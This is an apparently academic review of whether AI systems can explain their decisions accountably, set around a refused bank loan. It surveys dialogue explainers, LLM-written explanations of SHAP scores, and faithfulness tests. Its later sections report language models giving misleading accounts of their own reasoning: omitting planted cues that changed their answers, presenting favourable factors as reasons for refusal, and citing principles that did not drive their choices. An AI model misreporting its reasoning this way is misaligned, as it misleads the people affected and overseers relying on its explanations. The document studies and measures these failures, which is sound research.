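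They don't think people owe explanations for everything, because explanations take time that could go to other work. In their view, society generally demands one when a decision affects someone else, when knowing about an error would make some difference, and when there is reason to suspect an error. The refused applicant easily meets the first condition. The second depends on whether the bank can reconsider the application or improve its model. There might be reason to suspect an error if the bank never checked the applicant's credit report, or if it approved someone almost identical.

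An explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a particular factor would have changed the decision, and why similar cases came out differently. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that a bank can often answer these by testing counterfactuals, without examining the model's internal workings. Similarly, a court can learn why a person acted without tracing signals through neurons. Testing counterfactuals also lets companies keep their trade secrets.

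They would hold AI to the human standard partly to stop people who are legally accountable from using AI to avoid that accountability. If a bank would have to explain a decision made by an employee, it should have to explain the same decision made by a program. But demanding much more of AI than of people could burden small companies, or lead developers to choose a less accurate system because it was easier to explain. They accept that a slightly less accurate loan model may be worth using if it lets people verify that the bank isn't discriminating.

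The comparison between humans and AI systems doesn't always favour humans, who are often wrong about their own reasons. A computer can repeat a decision exactly and feels no social pressure. However, an AI system has to be prepared in advance to explain its decisions. A doctor can usually explain a diagnosis months later, but an AI system can't reconstruct a decision if nobody stored the data. People can also explain themselves in terms that come up only during a dispute, while an AI system may need new training data to do that. For example, if a bank never recorded applicants' ages, it can't easily test whether its system used something else as a substitute for age.

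The main objection is that an AI system's explanation can be as good as a person's without making the system as accountable. When a loan officer explains a refusal, the officer's job and reputation are at stake, and a supervisor can demand a better answer. None of this is true of an AI system. By Kun's standard, it could answer all three questions perfectly and still not be accountable, because it would face no sanction.

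This objection weakens the idea of the model as a colleague more than it weakens Doshi-Velez and colleagues' proposal. They describe explanation as only one tool for accountability and want the people behind the system to remain legally accountable. They would also rely on statistics about a system's overall performance. These can reveal discrimination that no single case shows, though they can't establish who was at fault in a particular decision.

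### Three hard cases

Accountability doesn't require the original decision to have been right. Suppose the bank's system truthfully reports that the model refused the loan because the applicant rents a flat. The decision was bad, but accountability hasn't failed as long as someone can use the explanation to reverse the refusal and correct the model.

A truthful answer can still be inadequate. Loi and Spielkamp imagine a public employee who ranks job applicants with software that isn't suited to the post. She explains, sincerely, that she had little time and the software's ratings seemed the fairest option. But because she was poorly trained, she doesn't know the software's limits or why it ranked the candidates as it did. Loi and Spielkamp conclude that her explanation doesn't achieve accountability, and that blaming her wouldn't either. Someone who knows more also has to answer, perhaps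 the manager who encouraged her to use the software.

A sound justification that played no part in the decision is more troublesome. In the earlier example, the application exceeded the bank's cap on loans, but the model refused it because the applicant rents. If the bank cites the cap, it shows that the refusal was correct under its rules and that the applicant wasn't entitled to the loan. The bank may still owe the applicant more than this, because the cap wasn't why the model refused.

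But the applicant may find a better-paid job, apply for the same amount and be refused again, because the flat still causes the model to reject the application. Doshi-Velez and colleagues use a similar example to explain why people expect explanations to be causal. Someone told that low income decided the matter can reasonably expect a higher income to help. The bank has justified the outcome without explaining its conduct, and Bovens's definition requires both. The bank also hasn't answered in Smith's sense, because neither its staff nor the model had acted on the cap as a reason.

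In the remaining case, the answer is true and explains and justifies everything it should, but the person who receives it can't act on it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues say there is no point in demanding that a roulette player explain a winning bet, because the casino has no recourse and the situation won't repeat. An applicant with no way to appeal also lacks recourse, but the bank will go on using the model, so the explanation could still be useful to someone else.

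Bovens's definition allows for this, because the forum that hears the account doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. An audit office can expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. Similarly, an applicant could take the explanation to an ombudsman or a regulator, if one exists and will listen. Loi and Spielkamp also warn that if members of the public can question the official who used a program but not the company that designed it to serve other goals, they have answerability "only formally, but not substantially".

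## Dialogue systems that explain another model

According to premise (2), people can ask a conversational system questions and get answers. TalkToModel, Slack and colleagues' dialogue interface, is a fair test of this. It also works without code, as most of the people Lakkaraju and colleagues interviewed wanted. Premise (3) is stronger because the answer must also match what the separate predictive model did.

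### From a question to a reply

Suppose a bank's model estimates the risk of default from the loan amount, the length of the loan and the applicant's income. The average estimate is 30%, and the bank refuses anyone at 50% or more. The model estimates a 55% risk for application 214, and the loan officer types, "Why did the model refuse application 214?"

TalkToModel first translates the question into a query in a small programming language, with operations for selecting cases, changing their details, predicting outcomes and explaining predictions. Here the query would be roughly "filter: application = 214; explain". The language model can only produce valid queries, because the system sets the probability of any word that would break the grammar to zero. The grammar also depends on the dataset, so if the bank's data has no column for renting, no query can mention it. To train the language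 model, the system fills in templates with names and values from the data, which typically gives 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and queries.

The system then selects application 214 and computes several attributions, using SHAP and four versions of LIME that differ in how much weight they give to cases unlike this one. Suppose LIME finds that one extra unit of loan amount (5,000) adds 10 percentage points to the risk, one extra unit of length (a year) adds 8, and one extra unit of income (10,000) subtracts 6. Loan amount ranks first and income last.

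To choose between the attributions, the system makes small random changes to the top-ranked inputs. The score is the average of |f(x) − f(x + ε)| over 10,000 changes, where f is the model, x is the application and ε is the random change. The system does this for the top input, then the top two, and so on up to half the inputs, and adds up the results. With three inputs, it tests only the top one. If two attributions score almost the same, it picks the one whose ranking is more stable when the application changes slightly.

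Finally, the system puts the winning result into a template, and the officer reads that the most important features for application 214 are loan amount, length and income, in that order. The officer can then ask, "What if the loan was 5,000 smaller?" The system has an operation that retrieves the previous selection, so it applies the question to application 214. It lowers the amount, runs the model again and reports a risk of 45%, which would have meant approval.

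Slack and colleagues checked their query language against the question bank compiled by Liao and colleagues and found that it could express 30 of 31 questions. They had left out questions that go beyond the model and its data, such as what happened to other people who used the system. An applicant's question about why renting should matter would also go beyond them. For questions about the model and its data, premise (2) looks sound, provided the system understands what people ask.

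### What the evaluation measured

Slack and colleagues tested the translation step by having crowd workers reword sample questions about three datasets. The best translator produced exactly the right query for 64% of questions about German credit, 66% about criminal reoffending and 77% about diabetes. When questions needed combinations of operations not seen in training, accuracy fell to 45%, 24% and 51%. Exact matching is a strict test, since a slightly different query might return the same answer, and the translator was a small model by today's standards. Even so, these figures are low for a system meant to help people question important decisions.

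The results with users were much better. Slack and colleagues recruited 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with no experience of machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Each participant answered ten multiple-choice questions about a model that predicts diabetes, five with TalkToModel and five with explainerdashboard, a popular point-and-click tool. For example, they had to determine whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient, and how many people with diabetes the model had missed. Participants saw a tutorial for each tool and used the tools in random order.

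| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: answers correct | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Machine-learning group: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine-learning group: answers correct | 62.5% | 100% |

The healthcare workers got about half the questions right with the dashboard and almost four-fifths with TalkToModel, if unanswered questions count as wrong. Their median time per question was 159 seconds with the dashboard and 76 with TalkToModel.

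Participants mostly liked the system too. Among the healthcare workers, 73% agreed that they would be more likely to use it than the dashboard in future. Of the 13 people in the machine-learning group, 11 (85%) found it easier than the dashboard, but only seven said they would be more likely to use it, although the group had made no mistakes with it. One member of the group preferred to look at the data and reach a conclusion without help.

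After a short session, participants found TalkToModel more convenient than one particular dashboard. But they had no independent way to find out why the model had made a prediction, so their ratings don't show that TalkToModel's explanations were true.

The accuracy scores are better evidence, but they mostly measure how well people could find a result. Almost half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the top features for an individual prediction, which took several steps to look up. A question about which feature matters more can only be marked against some method's ranking, so participants could get full marks by reading the ranking correctly even if it misdescribed the model. None of them had to make or challenge a decision about a patient.

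### Misread questions and rival rankings

A false answer can arise at every stage, starting with the translation. In the user study, TalkToModel failed to resolve only six of more than 1,000 messages, but this count could miss questions it misunderstood. Because the translator can only write valid queries, a misread question still produces a query that runs and a fluent reply. The officer might ask about application 214 and get an answer about all applicants. The templates restate which cases the answer covers, so an attentive officer could notice the error.

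Even if the system understands the question, the answer may depend on the attribution method. In the example, LIME ranked the loan amount first, whereas SHAP would have reversed the order.

| Input | Applicant compared with average | LIME: effect of one more unit | SHAP: contribution to this risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | 0.5 units higher | +10 points | +5 points |
| Length of loan | 1 unit longer | +8 points | +8 points |
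| Income | 2 units lower | −6 points | +12 points |

Both columns correctly describe this imaginary model, which adds up the effects of its inputs. LIME's weights show how quickly the risk changes with each input, while SHAP's scores show how much each input contributes to the 25-point difference between this applicant's risk and the average.

TalkToModel's test would select LIME here. If the random changes have a standard deviation of 0.05 units, as in Slack and colleagues' settings, changing the loan amount moves the risk by about 0.4 points on average, while changing the income moves it by about 0.24. But this test favours methods that measure sensitivity to small changes, and the officer may want to know something else. The applicant would have had a risk of 43% and got the loan with an average income, but would have had a risk of 50% and still been refused with an average loan amount.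 So there is a good case for telling the applicant that low income was the main reason, although the system would list it last.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists, 84% of whom said they ran into disagreeing explanations in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) cites their work and points out that people in this position have little concrete evidence about which explanation, if any, to trust. It proposes training predictive models so that developers can control how much the explanations disagree. That might spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

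The wording can also overstate the results, even in a template. In one of Slack and colleagues' sample conversations, body mass index has an average rank of 2.86 out of eight features, and the system calls it "highly important". A rank doesn't show how large an effect is, so the third feature could matter almost as much as the first or hardly at all. Later in the same conversation, the system reports that the model is wrong for 100% of patients of a certain type, but there are only two such patients.

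In another of their examples, which is more serious, a user asks how lowering glucose would change the likelihood of a group of men having diabetes, and the system answers that it would decrease the chance by 20%. The system calculates this number by changing the glucose value in the data and running the model again. The number describes how the model's prediction would change, which isn't the same as what would happen to a man whose glucose fell. A doctor who took the answer literally would be treating a fact about the model as medical evidence.

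### When a language model writes the reply

A language model can write more readable replies than a template can, and it can explain why a factor might matter. But it can also misreport the scores, as with the $92,000 loan, or add reasons the predictive model never used.

In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) devised a way to measure some of these errors. They gave four language models the four largest SHAP scores for each of 60 predictions about football awards, credit and students' results, and told them to explain each prediction in about ten sentences. Another language model then extracted each text's claims about the inputs' order of importance, their values and the direction of their effects. At least 96% of the directions were right, about as many as in texts the researchers wrote themselves. The order was right less often, with accuracy as low as 82%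 for one model.

They then reversed the order and the directions in the tables before passing them on. A faithful text would have reported the altered tables, even if they looked odd. But the texts gave between 15% and 31% of the directions as they were in the original tables, while ordinary errors would have accounted for about 4%. Among the student predictions, this happened most with past failures, where the altered tables implied that failing classes helped a student pass.

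If a credit model treats missed payments as a good sign, it is probably broken, and anyone investigating it needs to know that. An explanation that replaces this strange result with a sensible one hides the fault, which makes this kind of error particularly bad for accountability.

The same thing happens with real results. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, remedial classes and law school admission. Each prompt included the three inputs with the largest SHAP scores.

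| Language model | Directions correct, all decisions | Directions correct, credit | Main inputs mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 92.7% | 99.9% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% | 81.0% | 99.6% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 67.8% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% | 60.5% | 97.0% |

Omissions were fairly rare, and the main problem was what the texts said about the inputs they mentioned. In 86% of direction errors, the text presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. In the credit data, for example, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour. GPT-4o mini never described this or two similar cases correctly, perhaps because they sound unfavourable.

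The language models sometimes made up a reason when the inputs didn't supply one. For a third of the students, all three main inputs pointed towards passing, but the researchers had set the cut-off so low that a 10% risk of failing was enough to place a student in remedial classes. A truthful explanation would have cited the low cut-off. Both Mistral models sometimes presented the favourable inputs as risks, telling students who had never failed a class that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini told some employees with outside job offers that they had received few, and suggested this might show a lack of confidence in their current role.

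These errors can affect some groups more than others. In the employment data, having one to five years' experience counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini nearly always described it as a drawback. More women than men had that much experience, so its explanations gave the most important input the right direction for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Removing gender from the prompt wouldn't solve this, because the error comes from the years of experience.

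The two most expensive models showed none of these group differences in accuracy, and newer models may do better still. But when prompts included the race of law school applicants, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes added a statement that race and gender had played no part. It did this in 38% of explanations for non-white applicants and 12% for white applicants. Explanations were limited to 250 words, and those with the statement covered fewer of the applicant's other details. Leaving race out of the prompt almost eliminated these statements.

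Both studies measure only whether the text matches the SHAP scores, so even a perfect result would not resolve the disagreement between LIME and SHAP.

### Checking the text before anyone reads it

Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend that any such system use tightly worded instructions, fixed output formats and a checking step. *Explingo* (Zytek et al., 2024), one of several versions researchers have tried, paired a language model that writes explanations with an automatic grader for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. A small set of good examples helped the writing model score highly. Developers can use the grades to see how well the system is doing, but grading alone doesn't stop a bad explanation from reaching the officer.

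In *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations*, Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues (2026) used one language model to write explanations and a second to accept or reject each one. The second model gives its decision, a short justification and one of six error types in a fixed format. If it rejects an explanation, the first model receives the justification and tries again. The researchers also read the explanations themselves and found errors, including missing inputs and unsupported causal claims, in 22% to 41% of the unchecked ones, depending on which of three fairly small models had written them.

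The best checker judged 95% of one writer's 940 explanations correctly. Of these, 209 were faulty, and based on the published scores, the checker would have accepted about 27 of them. Another model accepted so many faulty explanations that Mermigkis and colleagues stopped using it as a checker. The reliability of a check therefore depends on the model that performs it, and a user who knows that the text has passed a check may read it less critically.

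He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, rely less on a language model's judgement. One model writes the explanation, another only extracts the order, direction and value of each input from it, and ordinary code compares these with the SHAP table. The first model then revises the explanation using a list of the mismatches. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the number of unfaithful explanations fell from 30 in 100 to 6 after one revision and 3 after two. Adding a step to improve the flow of the text made the order of the inputs less accurate on four of the five datasets, probably because readers infer importance from the order of the sentences.

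These counts come from the system's own checker, which sometimes misread a correct text and reported an error. A majority vote among five language models helped in most cases. A bigger limitation is that the code can only check what is in the table. If an explanation correctly states the direction of a long loan's effect but adds that people who want long loans are bad at planning, it passes, because SHAP scores contain nothing about planning. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to detect unreasonable additions by using another language model to measure how unlikely they were. This worked on isolated sentences they had altered by hand, but not reliably on the explanations written from reversed tables.

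For a refused loan, the safest design is probably to show the query and the computed result next to the language model's text. The officer, or an auditor with access to the same version of the model, could then run the query again. The answer about the smaller loan is the easiest to confirm, because they only have to change the amount and check whether the risk is still 45%. To repeat the answer about the most important input, the auditor would also need to know the system's attribution method and settings, including those for random sampling. Getting the same ranking would show that the reply reported a real computation. The auditor could then try SHAP and find that income comes first.

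## Whether a model's explanation matches what drove its decision

A language model's self-explanation comes without scores to check it against, so researchers test premise (3) by comparing the explanation with the model's behaviour. They change something about a case, run the model again, and see whether the decision changes as the explanation implies it should.

### Why reading the explanation isn't enough

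Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people should have no part in judging whether an explanation is faithful. Anyone able to judge would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. When people rate explanations, they are rating plausibility. Comparing a model's explanation with a person's has the same problem, because the person describes how the model ought to decide. If the model decided badly, a faithful explanation may look poor.

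Explanations can help people make better decisions without being faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would tend to accept the answers with sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system worked. Similarly, if a bank's officers made fewer mistakes after reading explanations, the bank would know the explanations were useful but still wouldn't know whether they matched what drove the model's decisions.

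That leaves tests of behaviour, and these rest on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg found three in the existing research:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions about similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

Testing one fact at a time can easily miss what drove a decision. If a model refuses anyone who has a low income or rents a flat, an applicant with a low income who rents will still be refused when only one of those facts is changed. The tester would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

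An explanation also simplifies, so it will always depart from the model's reasoning on some inputs. Finding one such case is easy and proves little. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather measure how faithful explanations are for a particular model and task, or for a small group of similar cases. For a disputed loan, a measure covering similar applications would be most useful.

### Planting a cue

When the reasons for a model's decision are unknown, researchers can test its explanation by supplying a reason themselves. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The researcher asks again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, and the model switches to C. The added sentence probably changed the answer, so a faithful explanation should mention it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) requires an explanation to mention the added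 text if and only if it changed the decision. An explanation therefore also fails if it credits the professor when the model would have chosen C anyway. Most experiments with planted cues check only whether explanations omit a cue that changed the answer.

Turpin and colleagues made the method well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) recounts their finding that cues such as an answer from a supposed expert swayed models on a range of difficult tasks, but that the models' explanations left the cues out. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reported a manual check of 1,040 answers that agreed with a planted bias. For most types of bias, the models never mentioned the bias. For the type they mentioned most, no model did so more than 14% of the time.

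Those models were fairly weak. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. According to Young, when a cue changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the cue tended to be longer, so more detail didn't mean a more complete explanation. When further training made models use cues more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

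Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public, including some released in late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions, many of them on graduate-level science, first without a cue and then with each of six cues pointing to the same wrong answer. One cue only changed the order of the options and rarely had any effect. The other five, written as text, made models switch to the wrong answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the cue.

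| What the added text claimed | Times it changed the answer | Acknowledged in the chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% |

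The overall acknowledgment rate was 69.7%, but it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size had little to do with the rate. The two cues that models acknowledged least are also the ones most like what a bank's model might encounter, since an application file could easily contain a record of an earlier refusal or a note with a senior manager's opinion.

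These rates are much higher than Anthropic's, but they don't show that models have become more forthcoming. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 39% to 74.8% between the two studies, but Young suggests that the new cues were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and the judge may have applied a looser standard.

The measured rate of faithfulness depends heavily on the choice of judge. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. The differences were even larger for some cues. A method that began by searching for phrases such as "the professor said" found that models acknowledged the professor in 97.3% of cases, whereas Claude Sonnet 4, judging whether the reasoning depended on the professor, put the figure at 53.9%. A model that writes "the professor says C,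 but let me work it out" has mentioned the professor without acknowledging that the professor influenced its answer.

A loan applicant would normally see only the final answer. Using a rougher keyword search, Young found signs of the cue in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and none of its final answers. Young thinks the models suppress what they have recognised, but that may be too strong, because the prompt told them to select one answer and apparently didn't ask for reasons. Still, someone who read only the final answer would usually not have learned about the cue.

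Commercial models can have the same problem. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested three of them on medical questions with hints towards wrong answers. The models followed the hints between 74% and 85% of the time. Claude acknowledged the hint in about half of these cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier research in which reasoning models denied seeing hints they had demonstrably used.

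An explanation that doesn't mention a hint is harder to interpret. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) claims in its subtitle that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. This could happen if, for example, the professor's opinion led the model to reconsider C, and it then found an argument that decided its answer. Its explanation would be incomplete, but what it included would be true. The omission could still matter for accountability, because an applicant who hears about the argument but not the manager's note can't object to the note.

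### Predicting the next decision

Planted cues work as a test only if models follow them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that models do this less often as they improve, so the tests will eventually have nothing to measure. The models Young tested still switched to the suggested answer in 20% to 45% of trials on average. But tests with planted cues also provide little evidence about ordinary decisions, where nobody has planted a cue.

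Mayne and colleagues start from the premise that an accurate explanation of how a model decides should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. An officer who reads "income too low for the amount", for instance, would predict that the model will approve a similar applicant with a much higher income.

Their test puts another language model, the predictor, in the officer's place. The tested model reads a description of, say, a patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease, and explains why. The researchers then find a second patient in the same dataset who differs in at most two details. The predictor guesses what the tested model will answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once after reading it. The researchers compare both guesses with the tested model's actual answer.

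They score the improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 0.30, which means they eliminated 30% of the predictor's errors. A gain of 1 would mean the predictor made no errors with the explanations, and a negative gain would mean they made its predictions worse.

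Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Averaged over five predictors, the gains ranged from 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. With GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a gain of about 35%. The smallest models did worst, but beyond a modest size, larger models weren't consistently better. For the Qwen 3 models, the short explanations written for users helped more than the much longer chains of thought.

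This is good evidence that self-explanations contain information about how models decide, though it is harder to say how much. When the model's answer stayed the same, the predictors wrongly predicted a change between 17% and 39% of the time without the explanation and between 12% and 20% with it. Some of the gain may therefore come from correcting this tendency, which an explanation could do just by making the original answer sound well founded.

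The better predictors also benefited less from explanations, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points for the two most accurate and by 11 or 12 for the others. By the same formula, the gain was just under a quarter for those two and about a third for the others.

To test whether any sensible explanation would have helped, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but came from a different family.

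| Model family | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations helped predictors anticipate its answers more than another model's explanations did, even when the other model was stronger. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized how recently the employee had joined, while Claude's listed a mixture of salary, position, age and education. The two models then gave different predictions for a similar employee who had more education and had been there longer. All five predictors anticipated this difference when they read each model's own explanation, but got it wrong when the researchers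 swapped the explanations.

Mayne and colleagues attribute the difference to privileged access, knowledge a model has of itself that an outsider could not get by observing its behaviour. But the difference is small, since explanations from other models, which had played no part in the decision, produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain. The predictors seem to have benefited mostly from a sensible account of why a model might give that answer.

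Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors got the changed case wrong after reading it. About 5% to 15% of explanations met this definition, including 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures probably overstate how many explanations were false, because the definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right before reading the explanation. An honest explanation can also look misleading if the model gives inconsistent answers.

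One example is hard to excuse in this way. GPT-5.2 faced a driving dilemma in which going straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It went straight on, explaining that since the numbers were equal it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". The researchers then swapped the sexes. Following the same principle would have meant going straight on again and killing the women, but GPT-5.2 swerved and killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

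Either answer would have looked principled by itself. Only the second case showed that the stated principle hadn't determined the first answer. Similarly, a regulator who saw a single refusal citing the bank's cap on loans would have no reason to suspect that something else had determined it.

### Asking what would have changed the decision

Someone refused a loan is more likely to ask what they would have needed to get it than to ask for a general principle. A language model will also answer that question, perhaps by naming a salary. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such answers are correct.

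The researchers used prediction tasks simple enough that they could run each model on every possible case. One task was to predict from someone's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. The researchers used the complete set of answers to find the smallest change that would reverse each prediction. They then had seven models propose changes to reverse their own predictions, and checked the proposals by giving the altered case to the model in a fresh conversation.

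When the instructions didn't mention the size of the change, nearly all the changes worked, but they were far larger than necessary. In another task, models predicted whether a house would cost more than $1.5 million. To reverse a "no", OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. It was right that its answer would change, but such a large change gives almost no information about the point at which its answer switches.

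When the researchers told the models to make the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, the models usually changed too little. In the income task, the share of changes that reversed the prediction fell from 97% to 36% on average. Across all three tasks, the models found the smallest change about 15% of the time, and no model did so more than 32% of the time on any task.

Either mistake could harm a loan applicant. An applicant told to earn five times as much may give up when a small rise would have been enough. If told that another 2,000 a year would do, they may wait for the rise, reapply and be refused again.

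If a model's answers shifted with the wording of a task, it could not be expected to predict where they change. To check for this, Mayne and colleagues reworded the income task in 50 ways for one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B. Of the changes that had originally failed, 91.4% failed under every wording. The point at which the model's answer changed was therefore mostly stable, but the model could not identify it.

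More recent results look better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models edit texts to change their own verdicts, either on a film review or on whether one sentence followed from another. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, whereas the 2025 experiments had found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. Most of the edits stayed close to the original text.

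The tasks may account for the difference. A model can often reverse its verdict on a review by replacing "dreadful" with "wonderful", but to answer a loan applicant it has to find the income at which its decision would change. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how close each edit was to the original but did not test whether a smaller edit would have worked. The 2025 tasks are therefore a better guide to questions about loans, though both studies used models that are now old.

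To improve the explanations, Kalyvas and colleagues also told the models to identify the key evidence for their verdict before editing it. The edits became smaller and closer to the evidence that people had marked as important, so the explanations were more plausible. But they were also less faithful, because the edits reversed the verdict less often.

### Whether explanations hide social bias

An explanation that omits an applicant's sex or race would be particularly worrying if either had affected the decision. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It preferred the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the sexes and changed nothing else, it preferred the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. If age and skills had determined its choice, it would have preferred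 the younger candidate again. Its explanations cited skills, character and age, but never sex.

To look for such patterns more systematically, Matton and colleagues had another language model list the main facts in a question and write new versions with one fact changed or removed. They collected 50 answers to each version, then measured how much each fact affected the answers and how often the explanations implied that it had. Their measure of faithfulness is the correlation between the two, so a score of 1 means that the explanations give most attention to the facts with the largest effects.

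On questions designed to provoke stereotypes, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. With only 30 questions, the differences between models could easily be due to chance. One question described a rich man and a poor man volunteering at a bake sale and asked which was generally incompetent. The models nearly always declined to choose, and the two GPT models explained that the situation was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the references to the men's wealth, leaving the question at least as ambiguous, the GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help with the measurements.

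Matton and colleagues think the models had been trained to avoid such judgements when a question mentions social groups. This is a respectable reason for declining, but the models gave a different one. Explanations also left out influential factors when the subject wasn't sensitive. In a medical question about a young woman who had collapsed, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, but its explanations never mentioned it. They nearly always cited her vital signs, which had much less effect.

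The 2026 prediction test suggests the opposite. Mayne and colleagues examined which changes in a case's details made a highly misleading explanation more likely. When models predicted incomes from census data, changes in sex, race or age did not affect the risk. A change in education raised it by 40% or 60% (the paper gives both figures). The researchers conclude that the main problem is that models have trouble describing how they use the details most relevant to a task, not that they hide social bias.

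The two findings can be reconciled. Matton and colleagues used questions that were likely to elicit prejudiced answers and that also contained an innocuous reason for giving them, whereas the census task gives a model little reason to avoid mentioning sex or race. The 2026 study also found only that explanations were no more misleading when race changed than when it didn't, which could be because race rarely affected the predictions. A model that seldom uses race could produce this result even if its explanations concealed that use every time.

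The prediction test itself produced some evidence for concealment. GPT-5.2's driving dilemma came from this test, and across all 18 models the average gain on such dilemmas was only 6%, compared with 43% on predicting diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on the dilemmas was −30%, so the predictors would have done better without its explanations.

For a bank, whether its own model has a hidden bias matters more than which pattern is more common. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a test for such biases and applies it to hiring, university admissions and 2,500 artificial loan applications. The test changes a detail such as the applicant's sex. If the decisions shift by a statistically significant amount and the model's reasoning doesn't mention that detail, the shift counts as a hidden bias. The test found some hidden biases in hiring. It requires many applications, so no single applicant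 could run it.

### Objections to the tests

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that most tests of faithfulness don't suit language models, because all three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified can fail. The same model can give different answers to the same prompt. It can also treat two prompts differently when a person would consider them the same, sometimes just because a comma was removed. Finally, it may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training, so that it still labels a review as negative after someone has deleted all the negative words.

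They add that altered cases may look so unnatural that a model refuses to answer, or may contain patterns it can exploit to do well on the test. Asking for an explanation can also affect the decision, in which case the researchers are no longer explaining the decision the model would otherwise have made.

These problems affect some experiments more than others. Young ran each prompt only once, so some of the changed answers may have had nothing to do with the cue, although it would be a coincidence if they all moved to the answer the cue suggested. Matton and colleagues collected 50 answers to each version for this reason, but they had a language model write the versions. Mayne and colleagues took nearly all the cases in their 2026 test from real records to avoid artificial ones. When they tried three prompts with one model, the gain stayed between 26% and 30%.

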